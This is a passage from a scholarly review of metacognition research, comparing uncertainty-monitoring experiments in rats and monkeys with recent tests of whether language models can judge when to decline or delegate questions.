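In the other paper called *Metacognition in animals*, Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti derive similar behaviour from payoffs. Their simulated animal has a noisy impression *x* of the stimulus and picks the response with the highest expected reward. For a rat judging whether a noise was long, the expected reward for pressing the "long" lever is

*Q*<sub>long</sub>(*x*) = *P*(long | *x*) × *A*,

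where *P*(long | *x*) is the probability that the noise was long, given the impression, and *A* is the reward for a correct answer.

This simple version fails for Foote and Crystal's rats. Even a blind guess yielded as many pellets on average as declining, so declining never yielded more than answering, yet the rats still declined. The researchers therefore added risk aversion, which is well documented in animals, by replacing *A* with *A*<sup>*c*</sup>. At the best-fitting value, *c* = 0.46, the six pellets for a correct answer are worth about 2.28 units to the rat and the three for declining about 1.66, so it declines whenever its chance of being right is below 1.66 / 2.28, or 73%.

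With this change, the model shows both signatures. It adequately fits how often the rats declined tests, though it underestimates the rate for the easiest ones. It also predicts an accuracy advantage at every duration, while the rats showed one only on the hardest tests.

The model fit memory tasks less well. Jozefowiez and colleagues assumed that the remembered stimulus becomes noisier as the delay goes on. Their simulated animal then declined more often as the delay lengthened, up to a point, and less often after that, whereas Hampton's monkeys kept declining more often. The researchers fixed this by letting the simulated animal use the length of the delay as a second cue.

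Some independent evidence supports this repair. When Hampton varied the delay, one of his two monkeys declined more after long delays but was no more accurate on the tests it chose. This is what one would expect if the monkey was going by elapsed time, and pigeons behave the same way. The monkeys had only 100 trials with the full range of delays, which may be too few to learn how much reward to expect after each delay. Jozefowiez and colleagues answer that both monkeys had already trained extensively with two delays and could have generalised from those. But elapsed time alone cannot explain why the other monkey was more accurate on the tests it chose, so the model still needs the noisy memory.

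They also say that their model may not be able to explain the transfer of wagering from perceptual tasks to a memory task in Kornell, Son and Terrace's experiment. If the model does fail there, they say, the failure counts only against this model, because someone may find another that works without metacognition. That is logically right, but it also means that no result could count against their general position unless someone produces a working model of metacognition that fits better, which is the test they ask for.

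### Learning from delayed feedback

Both models depend on the animal having learned what usually follows each response. Smith's group therefore tried to prevent this learning with deferred feedback, giving rewards and penalties only after a block of trials. Monkeys still avoided the hardest trials, and for a time reinforcement seemed unable to explain these data.

Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals*, argued that a simple form of reinforcement learning could explain the results of a 2010 experiment by Justin Couchman and colleagues without self-monitoring. The model assumes that an animal keeps a running record of how well each response to each stimulus has turned out, and comes to favour the responses with the best record.

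Deferring feedback weakens this kind of learning but does not necessarily stop it. Suppose an animal gets feedback after each block of four trials and credits each response with the block's average result. If it is right on 80% of the other three trials, a response that is right 95% of the time will be credited with an average of about 84% correct, and one that is right 50% of the time with about 73%. The gap shrinks from 45 points to about 11, so the animal could still learn the difference but would need many more trials.

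So deferred feedback alone does not exclude reinforcement learning. Whether a particular monkey learned this way depends on how many trials it had and whether its declining followed its own record of errors.

### Public cues and private ones

The models all describe one type of alternative to self-monitoring. Hampton classifies the alternatives more broadly, by whether the animal's information is private or public. A psychologist asked whether they remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book has to search their own memory. If asked whether they could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, they can say yes without searching, and any of their friends could say the same about them.

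He distinguishes four classes of mechanism that could lead an animal to decline the right tests:

- Environmental cues are features of the surroundings that go with difficulty, such as the pitch of the dolphin's tones.
- Behavioural cues come from the animal itself, such as the slow answers of Kornell's monkeys.
- In response competition, the animal makes no judgement at all. A rat that knows where the food is in a maze runs straight to it, and so has less opportunity to explore.
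- Introspection means that the animal perceives its own mental state. A monkey might detect that a memory is present without knowing its content, or call up the picture and respond to how vivid it is.

Hampton treats the first three as public or otherwise simple mechanisms and infers introspection only when they fail to explain the results. Of the seven sets of experiments he scores, only his own 2001 study rules out each of the three or makes it unlikely.

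This elimination has a gap. The noisy impression in the worked example is private, since no onlooker can see it, and it is neither an environmental cue nor a behaviour. The early choice in Hampton's experiment also rules out response competition. None of the three filters would therefore exclude a monkey that had learned to accept tests when its memory trace was strong, and its behaviour would be classed as introspection by default. Hampton says that his list is probably incomplete, and the weak-trace explanation supports this.

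### Beliefs of different strengths

The philosopher Peter Carruthers reached a sceptical conclusion in 2008 without relying on conditioning. As Crystal and Foote summarise his account, the animal's states can all be "world-directed", that is, about the stimuli and rewards rather than about its own mind.

A monkey might see a display almost exactly as dense as the boundary and believe weakly that it is dense and slightly more weakly that it is sparse. The monkey wants food, wants to avoid a time-out and firmly believes that declining leads to the next trial. Its weak beliefs give it only a weak inclination to answer, so its inclination to decline may be stronger. Carruthers adds a "gate-keeping" mechanism that selects among goals of different strengths. Crystal and Foote think that a rule by which the strongest response wins would be enough without this mechanism.

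The account depends on the difference between having a weak belief and believing that one's belief is weak. A walker who half expects ice steps more carefully without having to think about how firm that expectation is. The same distinction appears mathematically in the payoff model. *P*(long | *x*) rises and falls with the rat's chance of being right, and an engineer would call it confidence, but it is the probability that the noise was long, not a probability about the rat's own belief.

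Carruthers's proposal covers more cases than the response-strength model because it does not depend on a history of reinforcement. An animal reasoning about a completely new task could still have weak beliefs about it. Transfer tests and deferred feedback therefore cannot refute the proposal, although they are useful against conditioning explanations. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers even endorses Smith's critique of associative explanations. He distinguishes metacognition as executive control, the deliberate management of a task, from metacognition as representing one's own mental states, which an animal could lack while still showing executive control.

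### What a good fit can establish

By 2015 Smith was objecting to how others used models he had helped to introduce. In *Formal models in animal-metacognition research*, Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015) fitted two models to about 3,000 trials from a macaque that classified displays as sparse or dense and could decline. Each model had two adjustable numbers. In the associative model, the strength of answering fell with the monkey's past errors and the strength of declining was constant. Its predictions missed the monkey's response rates by an average of 1.9 percentage points. In the model they called metacognitive, the monkey declined when its confidence fell between two criteria, and the predictions missed by an average of 1.4 points.

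When the metacognitive model was fitted to the associative model's predictions, the two differed by only about a tenth of a percentage point, which matters more than the slightly better fit. The worked example shows why they were so close. If the fixed declining strength of 0.2 is replaced with two criteria, at −1.8 and 1.8, and the animal declines whenever its impression falls between them, it behaves the same on every trial. Criteria *w* steps from the boundary always give the same behaviour as a declining strength of exp(−0.5(5 − *w*)), so moving them out to 3 steps is the same as raising the strength to 0.37.

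Smith and colleagues conclude that what goes on in the animal's mind cannot be determined from either fit. They argue that inferring conditioning from a good fit is affirming the consequent, since several other processes would have produced the same graph. They add that researchers choose the models' parameters after seeing the data, which makes a good fit easy to achieve.

The history of the models supports this last complaint. Jozefowiez and colleagues added risk aversion when the rats declined more than expected, and elapsed time when the monkeys did. In a deferred-feedback experiment, the displays one monkey declined most often were not the ones it most often got wrong, and Crystal and Foote suggested that an extra bias parameter would account for the difference. Each addition is reasonable on its own, but a model that needs a new part after each failure has not predicted much.

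However, the complaint does not restore the two signatures as evidence of metacognition. Researchers had claimed that an animal without metacognition could not produce a chosen-forced advantage. One working counterexample refutes that claim, even if no real animal works that way and the author tuned the model afterwards. Nobody had to build the advantage into the model, because it follows from noise and a fixed readiness to decline.

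The equivalence also weakens Smith's case more than the 2015 paper acknowledges. The "metacognitive" model contains an impression of density and two cut-offs, and nothing in it represents the monkey's own state. If the data cannot distinguish it from the associative model, they provide no evidence that the monkey has a second-order state or that it lacks one. Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti therefore go too far when they write that Occam's razor "almost compels" the conclusion that animals lack metacognition.

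Models can be more useful when data can contradict them. Smith and colleagues give an example from research on categories. One theory holds that animals store every example of a category separately. It implies that animals will accept even a perfectly typical new item at less than the highest possible rate, because no item can be close to all the stored examples at once. But a macaque accepted typical items at the highest possible rate, and the theory's predictions were wrong by about 10 percentage points for each type of item.

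### The dispute over parsimony

If two explanations fit equally well, many comparative psychologists choose the lower-level one. Crystal and Foote defend this as a rule about the burden of proof. If metacognition explained a result that low-level models could not, they would change their minds and reinterpret the older experiments as evidence of metacognition too.

Smith (2003), in *Why Cognitive Psychologists Should Know Comparative Psychology*, had already argued that a standing preference for associative explanations harmed the field. In the macaques' memory-list task, no shape could signal a hard test, so the monkey had to use something like the strength of its memory. Smith considers this far removed from a light or tone that signals food. A researcher who calls both a "stimulus" keeps the simple explanation by broadening the word's meaning. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal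 Metacognition*, repeated that associative mechanisms explain some important results poorly.

The 2015 paper also questions whether the low-level explanation is actually simpler. Critics have proposed aversion to certain stimuli, reward history, response times and hesitation, switching between them from one experiment to the next, whereas a single ability to monitor uncertainty would cover all the tasks. This is a fair objection to explaining the whole literature with a different cue for each study. It has less force against a model that combines a noisy impression with a fixed readiness to decline, because that model also covers many tasks with one mechanism.

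Smith and colleagues also compare monkeys with people. Both produce nearly identical graphs in some of these tasks, and people say they decline because they feel unsure. To Smith and colleagues, it seems extravagant to explain the same graph by metacognition in people and conditioning in monkeys, especially when the two species share ancestry and similar brain structures. The shared biology is a good reason to take this argument seriously, but the matching graphs add no support, because Smith also argues that different processes can produce the same graph. Jozefowiez and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the resemblance and wonder whether people need metacognition for these tasks either.

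A fixed preference for the lowest-level account seems to have influenced what researchers could publish. Smith and colleagues report that editors and reviewers have recommended rejecting papers because an associative model fitted the data. If the model and its rival make identical predictions, such a decision is based only on that preference.

Crystal and Foote recommend simulating the low-level models before running an experiment, to look for a design in which the predictions differ. Foote (2010) tried this with rats that could hear a difficult noise again before classifying it. Metacognition predicted higher accuracy when the rats had to hear the repeat than when they had asked for it, because rats that asked would tend to be in a poor state to judge. The rats showed this pattern, which the alternative models did not predict.

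## Animal experiments that remove the cues

Foote's experiment with rats tested for a result that metacognition predicted and the rival models did not. In most work with monkeys, researchers instead removed something that an animal without self-monitoring would rely on, then checked whether the monkeys still declined the right tests. In their 2009 review, Smith and colleagues listed three such things: stimuli that the animal can learn to avoid, feedback that teaches it which ones to avoid, and a reward that makes declining attractive in itself.

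### Feedback that comes late and out of order

In *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals in the comparative study of uncertainty monitoring*, Smith, Redford and colleagues (2006) had two monkeys judge whether boxes of lit pixels were sparse or dense, or decline to judge. The monkeys received feedback only at the end of each block of trials, with all the rewards first and then all the time-outs.

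The sorting matters as much as the delay. Suppose a monkey makes one error in a block of four trials. If the outcomes came in the same order as the trials, a monkey with a good memory could match each outcome to its trial. With sorted feedback, it gets three pellets and then a time-out, whichever trial it got wrong.

One of the two monkeys still declined adaptively. The boxes had 26 levels of density, and "sparse" was the correct answer for levels 1 to 13. This monkey put its dividing line too low, at level 9, so it called many sparse boxes dense. On the tests it took, it was right 95% of the time at level 6 and 24% of the time at level 13, yet it declined both levels equally often. It declined less often the further the density was from level 9, in either direction.

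These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the monkey relied on a learned record of its errors. With only two possible answers, a monkey that is right 24% of the time could be right 76% of the time by switching every answer. If this monkey had learned from its results at level 13, it should have changed its answer or declined more often.

But a monkey that could tell how likely it was to be right should also have declined more at level 13. People are often confidently wrong too, so the result doesn't rule out self-monitoring. It suggests, though, that the monkey was responding to the distance from its own dividing line. The two-criterion model described earlier also responds to that distance, without representing anything about the monkey itself.

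The control was also incomplete, because the monkey briefly received trial-by-trial feedback on the easiest boxes at both ends when it moved to a new range of densities. The response-strength model needs training only at the extremes, since its responses weaken towards the middle even without experience there. The results under deferred feedback therefore count against the explanation that the monkey relied on a record of individual hard stimuli, but not against the response-strength model, provided that model includes a bias that shifts the dividing line.

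Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, changed the task as well as the feedback. A monkey trained to judge whether boxes were sparse or dense might next judge whether lines were short or long, or whether ellipses were round or flat. In some of these tasks, the monkey could not use the amount of light on the screen to find the answer, so a habit of avoiding medium densities would not have helped. Feedback was still deferred and rearranged, and the monkeys declined the most difficult trials.

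An associative explanation now requires the monkey to have learned again in each task, using outcomes pooled over several trials. Le Pelley's model can learn this way in simulation. The mismatch between levels 6 and 13 is better evidence against such learning than the deferral itself, but it comes from one animal.

Smith and colleagues also warn against treating the removal of feedback as an ideal. Animals normally learn the limits of their competence from errors and punishments, and the researchers consider this learning a valid part of metacognition. An experiment that removes feedback cannot study how animals use it.

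### Taking the response to a new task

Another way to weaken a stimulus cue is to make difficulty depend on the relation between two stimuli. In a 1997 experiment by Shields, Smith and Washburn, monkeys saw two boxes of pixels and judged whether their densities were the same or different. The researchers varied the overall density, so no particular density signalled a hard trial. The monkeys declined trials most often when the difference was near the limit of what they could detect. Their pattern of responses correlated at 0.98 with that of six people.

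Smith and colleagues conclude that low-level stimulus cues cannot have triggered these responses. This is fair if "low-level" means the appearance of one box. But an onlooker could still measure the difference between the two boxes on the screen, so a more abstract public cue remains.

A transfer test goes further by offering the uncertainty response in a task where the animal has never used it. In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) immediately generalize the uncertain response*, Washburn, Smith and Shields (2006) gave four monkeys this option in two familiar tasks, without extra training. One was discrimination learning, in which the animal learns by trial and error which of two items brings food. The other was matching a sample to its mirror image. The monkeys declined to answer significantly less often on trials where they might have known the answer.

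Discrimination learning is a useful test because a monkey cannot know the answer the first time a pair appears. However, a new pair also looks unfamiliar, so a monkey could do well by declining any pair it had not seen before, without assessing its own knowledge.

Other experiments made it harder for monkeys to rely on habits tied to one task. In Smith, Redford and colleagues (2010), *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) adaptively monitor uncertainty while multi-tasking*, monkeys still used the uncertainty response adaptively while handling several tasks together. Kornell, Son and Terrace's monkeys, described earlier, also carried their wagering from perceptual tests to a memory test, though they could have used their own hesitation as a cue in both.

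### Five transfers by the same monkeys

In the thesis *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, Brown (2015) followed one group of monkeys through five successive transfers. Transfer was uneven, even though rhesus monkeys often pass these tests. Brown, Templer and Hampton published a paper from this line of work in 2017.

Twelve rhesus monkeys first learned to find a circle of a fixed size among three others. At the hardest of five levels, all four circles were the same size, so the monkey could only guess. A correct answer earned two pellets and declining to answer earned one, so a guess among four earned half a pellet on average. Declining therefore earned more on average whenever the chance of being right was below 50%.

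Eight of the twelve monkeys learned to decline the hardest tests at least 30 percentage points more often than the easiest, which was the criterion for continuing. Some monkeys that did not use the decline response appropriately received longer time-outs, of up to four minutes. Because the researchers trained the monkeys until they declined hard tests more often than easy ones, that pattern in the first task is not evidence of self-monitoring.

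These monkeys were also more accurate overall on tests they chose than on tests they had to take. But Brown found no difference in accuracy between chosen and forced tests of the same difficulty. The monkeys had apparently raised their overall score by declining the hard levels, which they could also have done by learning to respond to visible difficulty.

For each new task, the informative results come from the first session in which the monkeys could decline. The table gives the *p*-values for the two signatures, and a value below 0.05 is usually considered statistically significant.

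| New task | Monkeys | More declining on the hardest tests than on the easiest | Different accuracy on chosen and forced tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 8 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Length of an arc | 7 | below 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Rotation of a dot pattern | 7 | below 0.05 | below 0.05 |
| Memory, choice alongside the test | 7 | below 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Memory, choice before the test | 6 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

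In the first transfer, the monkeys declined 69% of the tests they could decline, compared with about 40% in the original task, and two monkeys declined all of them. The pattern became clearer with experience, and by the third transfer both signatures were significant. Brown suggests that the monkeys may have become more practised, that the decline response may have gained a broader meaning through use in several tasks, or that the monkeys may have stopped being surprised to see it in a new place.

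The early failures count against the idea that the monkeys already had a general sense of uncertainty and used it from the start, and also against the response-strength model. Brown had trained the monkeys to judge brightness before she let them decline, so their answers to the hard tests should already have been weak. By Crystal and Foote's argument about transfer, the monkeys should therefore have declined more on those tests from the first session. By the same argument, the later successes do not rule out a fixed readiness to decline.

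The monkeys' previous experience further complicates the interpretation. Six of the original twelve had taken part in a manual memory task that Templer and Hampton reported in 2012. Monkeys in that study were more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they had to take. Some of Brown's monkeys were therefore already familiar with declining tests when the experiment began.

### Memory tests with the same pictures every time

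In all of Brown's perceptual tasks, the stimuli themselves could signal whether a test was hard. Her memory tasks removed this cue by using the same four pictures in every test. The monkey saw one picture, waited between 0.2 and 48 seconds, and then had to find it among the four.

The length of the wait could still do so, as in Hampton's experiment, because the monkeys had already practised the memory task without the option to decline. The advantage in accuracy on chosen over forced tests is therefore the more informative measure, but it was not statistically significant in either memory transfer.

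Brown, Basile and colleagues (2019), in *Dissociation of memory signals for metamemory in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, later obtained a clearer result from eight monkeys experienced with these tasks. Each monkey completed ten sessions in which it chose before the test and ten in which it chose with the test pictures in view. The monkeys were more accurate on chosen tests than on forced tests both when they chose beforehand (*p* = 0.003) and when they chose with the pictures in view (*p* < 0.001), and the advantage was larger with the pictures in view.

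The researchers also tried to keep monkeys from declining nearly every test or almost none. If a monkey declined more than 70% of tests in a session, it had to touch the screen more times to collect the sure reward in the next session. If it declined fewer than 30%, it needed fewer touches. This changed the monkey's criterion for declining but gave no cue about which tests to decline, because the required number of touches stayed the same throughout a session.

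Brown and colleagues attribute the larger advantage to familiarity. They argue that a monkey choosing before the test can use only what it holds in working memory, whereas one that can see the pictures may also notice that one picture looks more familiar. The monkeys took longer to choose when the pictures were visible, which is consistent with weighing more information. But visible pictures also allow wavering and response competition, so the smaller advantage before the test is the better evidence.

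It is uncertain whether the monkeys use one signal for all these tasks. Memory strength cannot explain why a monkey declines a brightness test, so Brown considers either several task-specific cues or a more general sense of difficulty. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* (2022) reports that metacognition in four macaques was highly specific to either memory or perception, which favours at least partly separate signals. A monkey could still transfer the decline response between memory and perception tasks by learning a general rule to decline when the current signal is weak.

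### Seven explanations tested together

If each study excludes a different cue, a sceptic can propose a new explanation for each study. Basile, Schroeder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of seven hypotheses for metamemory performance in rhesus monkeys*, addressed this problem by testing seven explanations in one series of experiments. In their computer version of the tubes test, a monkey studied a corner of the screen or a photograph, and could then either take a memory test at once or see the answer again first.

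Six of the explanations do without memory monitoring:

- Behavioural cue association means that the monkey has learned that its own hesitation or wavering goes with failure.
- Rote response learning means that it has memorised which response pays on which kind of trial.
- Under expectancy violation, the monkey looks again because something it expected to see, such as the hiding of the food, did not happen.
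- Under response competition, the monkey looks only when its urge to answer is weak.
- A monkey with a generalised search strategy searches until it finds the answer and then takes it.
- In postural mediation, the monkey keeps its body turned towards the right place during the delay and so has no need to remember it.

Basile and colleagues found no evidence for any of these six explanations but repeatedly found evidence for the seventh, memory monitoring. The monkeys chose to see the answer again when their memory was poor, whether their memory varied naturally or the researchers had manipulated it. The researchers also found limited evidence that the monkeys responded to how easily a memory came to them.

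This series is stronger evidence than six separate failures to find a cue in six laboratories, because an explanation had to fit the whole series. The use of photographs also makes posture a less likely explanation, since a monkey can use its posture to keep track of a location but could hardly do so for a picture. The remaining explanation is that monkeys use the strength of a memory as a cue for seeking information. However, Crystal and Foote would call memory strength a primary representation, so the experiments narrow down the signal without settling whether using it amounts to self-monitoring.

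### Declining without a reward

Hampton's monkeys received food when they declined, which might have made declining attractive whether or not they were uncertain. Beran, Smith and colleagues (2006), in *Rhesus macaques (Macaca mulatta) monitor uncertainty during numerosity judgments*, removed this incentive from the task mentioned earlier, in which two macaques compared a number of dots with a central value. A monkey that declined received no food, token, hint or easier trial, only the next trial, chosen at random. The monkeys still declined most often where they made most of their errors, even though the central value varied from three to seven between sessions.

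Crystal and Foote replied that such a response still saves time by avoiding time-outs. Smith and colleagues point out that it saves time only if the animal uses it selectively. Suppose every trial takes 5 seconds and an error adds a 20-second time-out. Half the trials are easy, with 95% correct answers, and half are hard, with 50%. The animal earns one pellet for each correct answer:

| Strategy | Pellets per minute |
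|---|---|
| Answer every trial | 4.1 |
| Decline all the hard trials | 5.2 |
| Decline half the trials at random | 2.8 |

The time saved can explain why a monkey declines trials but not how it identifies the ones worth declining. Smith and colleagues argue that it must have some way to monitor difficulty or the risk of error. But a monkey could monitor difficulty without monitoring itself, since the number of dots is visible and a weak response to it would also be enough to identify those trials.

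They draw further support from a study in which Beran and colleagues gave six capuchin monkeys two tasks with the same boxes of pixels. In one, a "middle" response earned food when the pixel density was intermediate. In the other, the monkeys could decline intermediate boxes with an "uncertainty" response, which earned nothing. They readily learned the middle response but hardly used the uncertainty response.

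The researchers then greatly increased the penalty for errors by lengthening the time-out to 90 seconds, enough time for about 30 correctly answered trials. They also removed the easiest boxes so that the animals could no longer get enough rewards by always answering. Five of the six still hardly declined. The sixth began to decline, perhaps because switching repeatedly between the tasks had led it to treat the two responses as interchangeable.

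Smith and colleagues conclude that declining requires a different psychological process from learning to respond to middling stimuli. The comparison does show that an animal can recognise the middle of a scale without using the uncertainty response. But only one of the two responses earned food directly, so the capuchins may have used them differently because of the reward rather than because of what they could detect.

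Smith and colleagues make the same argument about pigeons, which learn associations well but had not shown convincing uncertainty monitoring by 2009. In data that Qu and colleagues later pooled, pigeons declined hard tests about as readily as rats did, which weakens this part of the argument.

### Giving working memory something else to do

A well-learned habit should need little attention, so in 2013 Smith, Coutinho, Church and Beran gave macaques a second task that occupied their working memory while they classified displays. The extra load reduced uncertainty responses, in which the animals declined to classify a display, more than it reduced ordinary responses. If declining were just another learned reaction to a display, the load should have affected both about equally.

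Unlike the transfer tests, this result concerns the resources that declining requires, so a sceptic cannot explain it simply by finding another cue on the screen. It supports the view that declining involves controlled decision-making.

However, a task can require working memory without requiring the animal to represent its own mind. For example, comparing two weak inclinations might require it even if neither inclination represents the animal's knowledge. Declining might also be disrupted more than the ordinary responses because it is less practised or less rewarding. The experiment is evidence that declining isn't an automatic reflex, but it doesn't establish a second-order state.

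### Controls that fail in different ways

Each control rules out some cues but leaves others. For example, an animal can still use its own hesitation as a cue in a transfer test, and it can still use the length of the wait when it has to choose early.

Researchers therefore need several controls with different weaknesses to be confident that an animal is monitoring itself. Suppose each of three controls misses a false case of self-monitoring one time in five. If they fail independently, all three will miss it one time in 125. If they all fail because they leave the same cue in place, all three will still miss it one time in five, and repeating the experiments with more animals won't help.

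Under all of these controls, a monkey could still use a private first-order signal, such as the strength of a memory trace, because the signal remains available when feedback is deferred, the task is new, the choice comes early or the reward is removed. Together, the experiments make it unlikely that monkeys depend only on visible cues, but they provide much less evidence about whether a monkey represents its memory as its own or merely acts on how strong the memory is.

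Combining results from different studies can also mislead. Subias and colleagues note that animals may use different strategies in different tasks. A monkey could rely on hesitation in a perceptual test and on elapsed time in a memory test, and pass both without having the general ability that the results seem to show. They suggest switching between tasks within a session and comparing the results with the predictions of computational models. Brown's series reduces the problem by following the same animals, but its long training gives them more chances to learn new cues.

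### Where the dispute stands

In *Animal Metacognition*, the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, Beran (2019) reports a stronger consensus than in 2009 that external cues and associative learning alone do not explain performance in many of these tests. Beran took part in several of the experiments, but researchers outside his group agree. Subias and colleagues wrote in 2024 that low-level associative learning cannot fully account for primates' behaviour.

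Beran notes that many researchers have adopted four criteria for metacognition that Hampton set out in 2009, though this does not amount to agreement that animals have metacognition. The criteria require a main behaviour that researchers can score, variation in how well the animal performs it, a second behaviour such as declining a trial, and a correlation between that second behaviour and performance. The simulated animal in the previous section meets all four. Meeting them does not rule out the possible cues, which Hampton treats separately.

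Crystal remains unpersuaded because of an older objection. Beran reports that Crystal wants researchers to test every claim against general models that lack metacognition, and to say at which stage of information processing the metacognition is supposed to occur.

Peter Carruthers and David Williams have a different objection. They accept that primates make flexible decisions under executive control, and do not think mere association explains the data better. In their view, an animal that declines a test is estimating risk, and one that looks into a tube is curious. An animal can act on its risk estimate or its curiosity without knowing that it has either.

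They support this view with a study of people. Autistic and non-autistic participants did equally well on an uncertainty task like those given to monkeys, but the autistic participants did worse when they had to state their confidence. Performance on one task had little or no relation to performance on the other, while stated confidence was related to the ability to understand other people's minds. These findings suggest the tasks draw on different abilities. They don't show that only the spoken judgement counts as metacognition, because that depends partly on how one defines the term.

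The philosophers disagree over that definition. Comstock argues that metacognition cannot be separated from consciousness, and that research on "implicit" metacognition is really research on cognition. Joëlle Proust agrees with Carruthers and Williams that animals may not represent their mental states as mental states, but she counts reliably monitoring progress towards an informational goal as a form of metacognition, which she calls procedural metacognition. Smith, Jackson and Church consider the basic question settled in the animals' favour and want to study how the monitoring system is organised.

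People often judge their own knowledge by external cues, so a rule that excludes every judgement based on such cues would exclude part of human metacognition too. Subias and colleagues question whether using these cues should automatically count against an animal. Ferrigno, Kornell and Cantlon found in 2017 that monkeys' confidence, like people's, could depend on how conspicuous a stimulus was rather than on how accurately they responded to it.

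## Language models that can decline or delegate a question

Researchers can ask a language model, unlike a monkey, how sure it is, but the reply is weak evidence that the model monitors itself. Models learn from human writing that includes many discussions of which questions are hard, so a model can give a plausible confidence rating by repeating how people talk about such questions. Ackerman (2025) argues in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* that models are particularly unsuited to giving trustworthy self-reports for this reason.

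Later training can distort the ratings too. Steyvers and Peters suggest that developers tune models towards the replies people prefer, and people tend to prefer replies without hedging. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) found that GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B mostly used a few high ratings, such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95.

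If ratings only repeat a common idea of difficulty, one model's rating should reveal little about that model. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested this with 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model whether it could answer a question, then compared models on questions where one said yes and another said no. On general knowledge, the model that said yes hardly did better than the other. The rank correlation averaged 0.037, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and it vanished among models of similar overall accuracy.

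Moran and Whiting read the replies to the mathematics problems, which had seemed to be an exception, and found that models trained to write out their reasoning had often solved the problem before saying whether they could. In those cases, a "yes" was based on a completed attempt, so it was not evidence that the model knew in advance that it could solve the problem. However, a single yes-or-no answer is a coarse measure and could have missed a weak graded signal.

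### The Delegate Game

Following the logic of the animal experiments, Ackerman gave models a choice instead of asking how confident they were. Each model first took a baseline test in which it had to answer every question. In the game, it could answer a question or delegate it to a teammate, and its goal was to maximise the team's correct answers. The prompt opened with a record of 50 earlier questions, which showed whether the teammate had been right on each but did not mark the model's own answers. If the teammate is right 40% of the time, a good player delegates whenever its own chance of being right is below 40%.

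The game used 447 hard science questions from the GPQA benchmark and 500 obscure factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. Each benchmark appeared in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version, making four question sets. The 17 model configurations date from February 2024 to August 2025 and include Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. On the baseline test, average accuracy ranged from 30% to 75% with multiple choice and from 9% to 42% with short answers.

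A model could play fairly well by delegating whatever looks hard. Ackerman therefore measured partial correlations, which remove the part of a relationship that other variables can predict:

partial *r* = correlation between (decision − decision predicted from cues) and (correctness − correctness predicted from cues).

"Correctness" is whether the model got the question right at baseline. The cues were the topic, the type of answer, the length of the question, its share of non-alphabetic characters and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. For models whose output token probabilities were available, Ackerman added the model's guess of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

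Even after these controls, many models were more likely to answer questions they had answered correctly at baseline, but the highest partial correlation for any model on any question set was 0.3, which accounts for about 9% of the remaining variation. Few models showed the effect on all four sets. Newer models generally did better than older ones.

Baseline correctness is a poor stand-in for uncertainty, because a model can be unsure and guess right. Ackerman also used the entropy of the model's baseline answer, which measures how widely it spread its probability over the options:

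*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

Entropy is about 0.24 bits when a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each, and 2 bits when it gives each option 25%. The partial correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model when entropy was used instead of correctness. Most models whose probabilities are available showed a significant relation on both multiple-choice sets.

Surface cues often predicted delegation as well as or better than either measure. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numeric answers, although they were better than average at answering them. Models relying only on a sense of their own knowledge should have delegated fewer of these questions.

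Models also differed in their criterion for answering rather than delegating. The OpenAI models leaned towards answering, and some models hardly delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) achieved a team accuracy higher than both its own and its teammate's, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones. When Ackerman let Claude Opus 4.1 explain its choices, the model gave its score on the 50 earlier questions as 22% in one reply and 64% in another, though the prompt did not include that score.

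The main game allows response competition, because the model can answer or delegate in the same reply and might answer only because a candidate answer is stronger than the option to delegate. In a control version, the model first gave only its decision and saw the question again if it chose to answer. Models that had done well in the main game generally still showed the effect, but it was smaller. This control is weaker than Hampton's early choice, because the models could see the question while deciding and could begin to work out an answer.

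Choices were nonetheless better evidence than ratings. When Ackerman asked the same models to rate their confidence, the ratings usually followed surface cues more closely, and entropy less closely, than the models' decisions to delegate did. In a simpler game, where the model could pass and lost a point for each error, its choices also followed its estimate of how hard people would find the question more closely than they did in the Delegate Game.

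The partial correlations control only for the cues Ackerman measured. A question that leaves GPT-4o unsure will often leave GPT-4.1 unsure too, for reasons that neither length nor topic captures. If another model's entropy predicted GPT-4o's delegation as well as GPT-4o's own did, the signal would be information about the question, not about GPT-4o specifically. Ackerman's controls do not include that comparison. The results therefore show that some models act on a signal related to their own uncertainty, but not how much of that signal is specific to the model.

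*Nudgeability* (2026) studies a similar decision, in which a reasoning model can answer a problem itself or call a software tool. The researchers inserted a sentence expressing confidence or doubt into the model's reasoning, then checked whether the model used the tool more on problems it fails without help and less on those it solves. The models followed the inserted sentences whether or not they could solve the problem alone, so a model that calls a tool after expressing doubt may be responding to the wording of its reasoning rather than to uncertainty about its own ability.

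### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can anticipate which answer it would give. Ackerman gave the model a question from its baseline test, told it that its earlier answer was wrong, and required it to choose a different one. The model was not shown its earlier answer, which was sometimes correct. A model that could work out its earlier answer would avoid that option.

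Models sometimes change their answers merely because the prompt has changed. To measure this, Ackerman ran a neutral version, which told the model that its response had been "lost in transmission" and asked it to choose again. The score is the extra change as a share of what was possible:

normalised lift = (change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate).

A model that changes 20% of its answers under the neutral prompt and 50% in the game scores 0.30 / 0.80, or about 0.38.

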